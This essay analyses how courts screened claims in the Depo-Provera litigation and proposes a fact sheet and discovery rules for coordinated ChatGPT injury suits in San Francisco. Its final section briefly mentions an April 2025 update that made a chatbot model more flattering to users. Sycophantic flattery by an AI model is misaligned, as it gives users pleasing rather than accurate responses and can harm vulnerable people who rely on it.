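Many of the faults were harmless. Most of the early errors in complaints were in the case captions, according to the court's *Case Management Order No. 5* (2025). BrownGreer said women could avoid many proof-of-use problems by listing every name they had ever used, because old medical records were often under a previous name. At least seven women appeared to have two suits, filed by different lawyers.

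Some women had used the drug so long ago that no record survived. *Pretrial Order No. 22A* (2025), which the two sides negotiated, made an exception for women who had used it only before June 2005. Such a woman had to name every clinic and pharmacy that had supplied the drug, ask each for records, and submit the replies showing that none existed. This excused her only for the time being, and Pfizer could still argue later that her evidence was too weak. Rodgers had held two hearings on these exceptions by March 2026 and found good cause both times.

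The parties announced a settlement in June 2026. *Case Management Order No. 12* (2026) reports that there were 6,289 federal suits by late July and that the parties estimated roughly 80 percent of the plaintiffs would qualify for payment. The lead lawyers told Rodgers that the early checks had been "integral" to settling so soon. The checks established only that a woman had used the drug and had a tumor. Rodgers had not yet ruled on whether Depo-Provera can cause meningiomas, and no later ruling will change who qualifies for payment.

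Her orders also did not cover suits in state courts. Minnesota had one Depo-Provera case with multiple plaintiffs in March 2026. By late July it had 72 cases with 6,899 plaintiffs, which was more plaintiffs than there were federal suits. Lawyers may have chosen Minnesota for its filing deadlines or its injury law rather than to avoid the checks. Still, if San Francisco adopts strict rules, lawyers could file weak chatbot claims in other courts.

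### Lone Pine orders

A Lone Pine order, named after a 1986 New Jersey case about a landfill, requires more than proof of use and diagnosis. Each plaintiff must produce basic evidence of exposure and causation or face dismissal. Yeary (2012), writing on a defense lawyers' blog, argued that such an order costs defendants far less than collecting records and hiring experts in hundreds of cases before a court dismisses claims that were "meritless or fraudulent from the start." She is right about the defendants' costs, but the order shifts much of the expense to plaintiffs, including those with good claims.

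Rodgers issued an order of this kind in August 2026, mainly for women who turn down the settlement and for new plaintiffs. The court's *Case Management Order No. 14* (2026) gives each of them 90 days to produce a long sworn fact sheet, her medical records and an expert's opinion that the drug, and not something else, caused her tumor. Her lawyer must swear that he has met her and personally investigated her claim. Rodgers will strike any report written from a template, a rule that would have caught some of the silica doctors. A woman who tried to comply on time gets 30 days to fix mistakes before the court permanently dismisses her case.

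This puts heavy pressure on a woman to settle even if her claim is strong, because she has to pay for an expert first. Rodgers could defend her order by pointing to its timing, since Pfizer had already produced more than ten million pages and five experts had written reports on general causation for the plaintiffs. Women who continued could use that work if their lawyers had joined the cost-sharing agreement. The order cites the Zostavax vaccine litigation, in which a judge took the same step after three years of discovery.

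California judges have similar powers. In *Cottle v. Superior Court* (1992), a state appeals court allowed a trial judge to demand basic proof of causation from people who blamed a former waste site for their illnesses. Such an order would come too soon in San Francisco, because an expert would have to swear that ChatGPT caused an illness before OpenAI had produced the complete logs or its own test results. The judge can fairly ask for proof of use and illness now, and for proof of causation after the companies hand over their records.

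### Recruiters, funders and SB 37

In July 2025 Rodgers required disclosure of outside funding, according to the court's *Depo-Provera Liability Litigation, MDL No. 3140 Orders By Date*. That information would have been useful in the mesh cases, where lenders paid for operations that made claims worth more. But a loan is not evidence that a claim is false, and a defendant who learns that a plaintiff is deep in debt can wait for her to accept less. A judge can prevent this by having the details sent to a neutral official instead.

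California's Senate Bill 37, in force since January 2026, regulates how lawyers recruit clients before a case reaches court. It tightened the rules on advertising and solicitation and expanded people's power to sue over unlawful advertisements. It might restrain a firm that promised easy money to anyone who had used a chatbot.

SB 37 would probably have done less about the men handing out cash in Los Angeles. California already banned such recruiting and treated fee contracts obtained through it as void. The difficulty was finding out who had sent the men. Asking every plaintiff about payments on a sworn form at the start might have revealed the scheme before the county agreed to pay $4 billion.

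### What the San Francisco judge has ordered

Judge Stephen Murphy granted coordination in February 2026 and put the suits on hold until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). In August, the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, one liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee. He said he would change the team if its members failed to cooperate, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The warning may matter because one of the main plaintiffs' firms had opposed coordination.

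Published accounts of the case up to early December 2026 mention no order from Schulman on fact sheets, chat logs, test cases or a trial date. If he has not issued one, he can still set the rules while there are only dozens of suits.

### A proposed fact sheet for chatbot claims

The fact sheet below is a proposal that no court has adopted. Each item responds to something that went wrong, or could not be checked, in an earlier case.

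| Item | What the plaintiff provides | Reason for asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accounts | Every chatbot account used in the two years before the injury, with usernames, emails and phone numbers, including other companies' products | Plaintiffs suing Garlock left out other companies' asbestos |
| 2. Model and dates | First use, periods of heavy use, the model if known, and whether memory was on | Tests of one version may not apply to another |
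| 3. Complete log | A full, unedited export from each account, with a list of known deletions | Each side in the Raine case relies on its own selection |
| 4. First symptoms | The date, who noticed, and any messages from that time | Twelve of 29 Swedish women had fallen ill before their implants |
| 5. Care before and after | Mental health care, medication and drug use from five years before heavy use began | Most silica doctors never ruled out other causes |
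| 6. First diagnosis | Who made it, when, whether that person treated the plaintiff, and who arranged the visit | Twelve doctors diagnosed about 9,000 silica plaintiffs |
| 7. Route to the lawyer | When and how the plaintiff first heard of such suits, the first contact with a lawyer, and any recruiter or referral | Strangers recruited mesh patients by phone |
| 8. Payments | Money or gifts for signing up, loans against the claim, and treatment that a lawyer or lender paid for | Los Angeles plaintiffs described cash payments |
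| 9. Other claims | Any other claim over the same injury, including social media suits | At least 6,000 silica plaintiffs had also claimed for asbestosis |

The plaintiff, like the expert, should date the first symptoms (item 4) before anyone goes through the chat log with him. Few users will know which model they talked to, so "I don't know" should be an acceptable answer to that part of item 2, and the company should supply that information.

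Items 6 to 8 are most useful when a neutral administrator can compare the forms. It is unremarkable for a lawyer to send one plaintiff to a psychiatrist, but if forty plaintiffs had the same psychiatrist, the same recruiter and diagnoses dated after they signed up, that would justify questioning the psychiatrist immediately. Rodgers's fact sheet already includes questions about when and how a woman learned of the litigation and when she first tried to contact a lawyer, so item 7 would add little to what a federal judge has already required.

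As in the Depo-Provera cases, the lawyer should also swear that he has met the client and investigated the claim, which a firm that signs clients after a ten-minute phone call could not honestly do.

### Privacy and grief

Psychiatric files and chat logs contain things people have told nobody else. Someone who sues over a mental illness cannot keep all of it private, but California law limits defendants to records relevant to the conditions in dispute. The company usually has the chat log already, so item 3 mainly gives the plaintiff's lawyers and the court the same record. A neutral psychiatrist could read the psychiatric file first and give the company only the relevant parts. The company could fairly object that one line about a missed prescription might decide the case, so the judge should read any disputed pages in private.

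Bereaved parents may not know their son's passwords or that he used a second app, and reading his last conversations could be unbearable. The form should let them answer that they don't know, and their lawyer can handle the export. The company can search for accounts under his email addresses and phone numbers. The family would still have to describe the months before his death, but their lawyer would need that information anyway.

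### Privilege over recruitment

Lawyers may say that items 7 and 8 intrude on attorney-client privilege. The privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, but usually not the date of their first meeting, the name of a stranger who handed out a phone number, or the fact that the stranger paid $50. California treats a written fee contract as confidential, so the form omits it.

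A plaintiff who took money may still have a true claim. Most of the first seven paid plaintiffs in Los Angeles said theirs were true. Such a plaintiff might reasonably fear that admitting the payment will ruin the claim, so the form should state that the judge will not dismiss a claim because of a payment alone, and that a payment will lead to questions for the lawyer and the recruiter.

### Honest plaintiffs without records

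Strict proof requirements can exclude more honest people than liars. Suppose 1,000 people sue, 50 of whom invented their illness, and the court demands a hospital record from everyone. That might stop 45 of the 50. But if one in ten of the other 950 never went to a hospital, it would also exclude 95 honest people.

In November 2026, the judge overseeing lawsuits over PFAS, long-lasting chemicals used in firefighting foam, ordered more than 400 cases dismissed because the plaintiffs could not produce medical records (Fisher, 2026, *No medical records, no case*), though some of them may have been ill.

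Rodgers's exception for old prescriptions is a good model for chatbot plaintiffs without medical records. Such a plaintiff could list everyone who might have records, show that he asked them, and submit any messages or other papers that survive from the time. If nothing survives, the court could arrange an independent examination and have all the parties share the cost. The first time a court dismisses his case for missing records, it should let him sue again if they turn up, unless he ignored its orders.

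### What the companies should have to produce

These demands would be unfair if they applied only to plaintiffs. As soon as a company learns of a claim, it should preserve the user's account, including any deleted chats it still has. It should then identify the model and memory settings used in each conversation, any safety warnings its systems raised and any staff review. A court also needs working copies of the models, including the retired GPT-4o, and the results of the company's own tests, such as the small trial before the April 2025 update that made the model more flattering.

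If a plaintiff has 90 days to complete the fact sheet, that period should start when the company delivers the account data. Otherwise the company could delay handing over the chat log and then ask the judge to dismiss the claim because the plaintiff didn't have it. If the company destroyed chats after learning of the claim, the judge could let the jury infer that those chats would have helped the plaintiff.

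Companies will object that this exposes trade secrets and other users' private conversations. A judge can seal the technical material, and the account data would come only from people who are suing or from the estates of those who died. The cost is also small at this stage, since the account records in San Francisco concern 33 suits, whereas Pfizer had to search for more than ten million pages.
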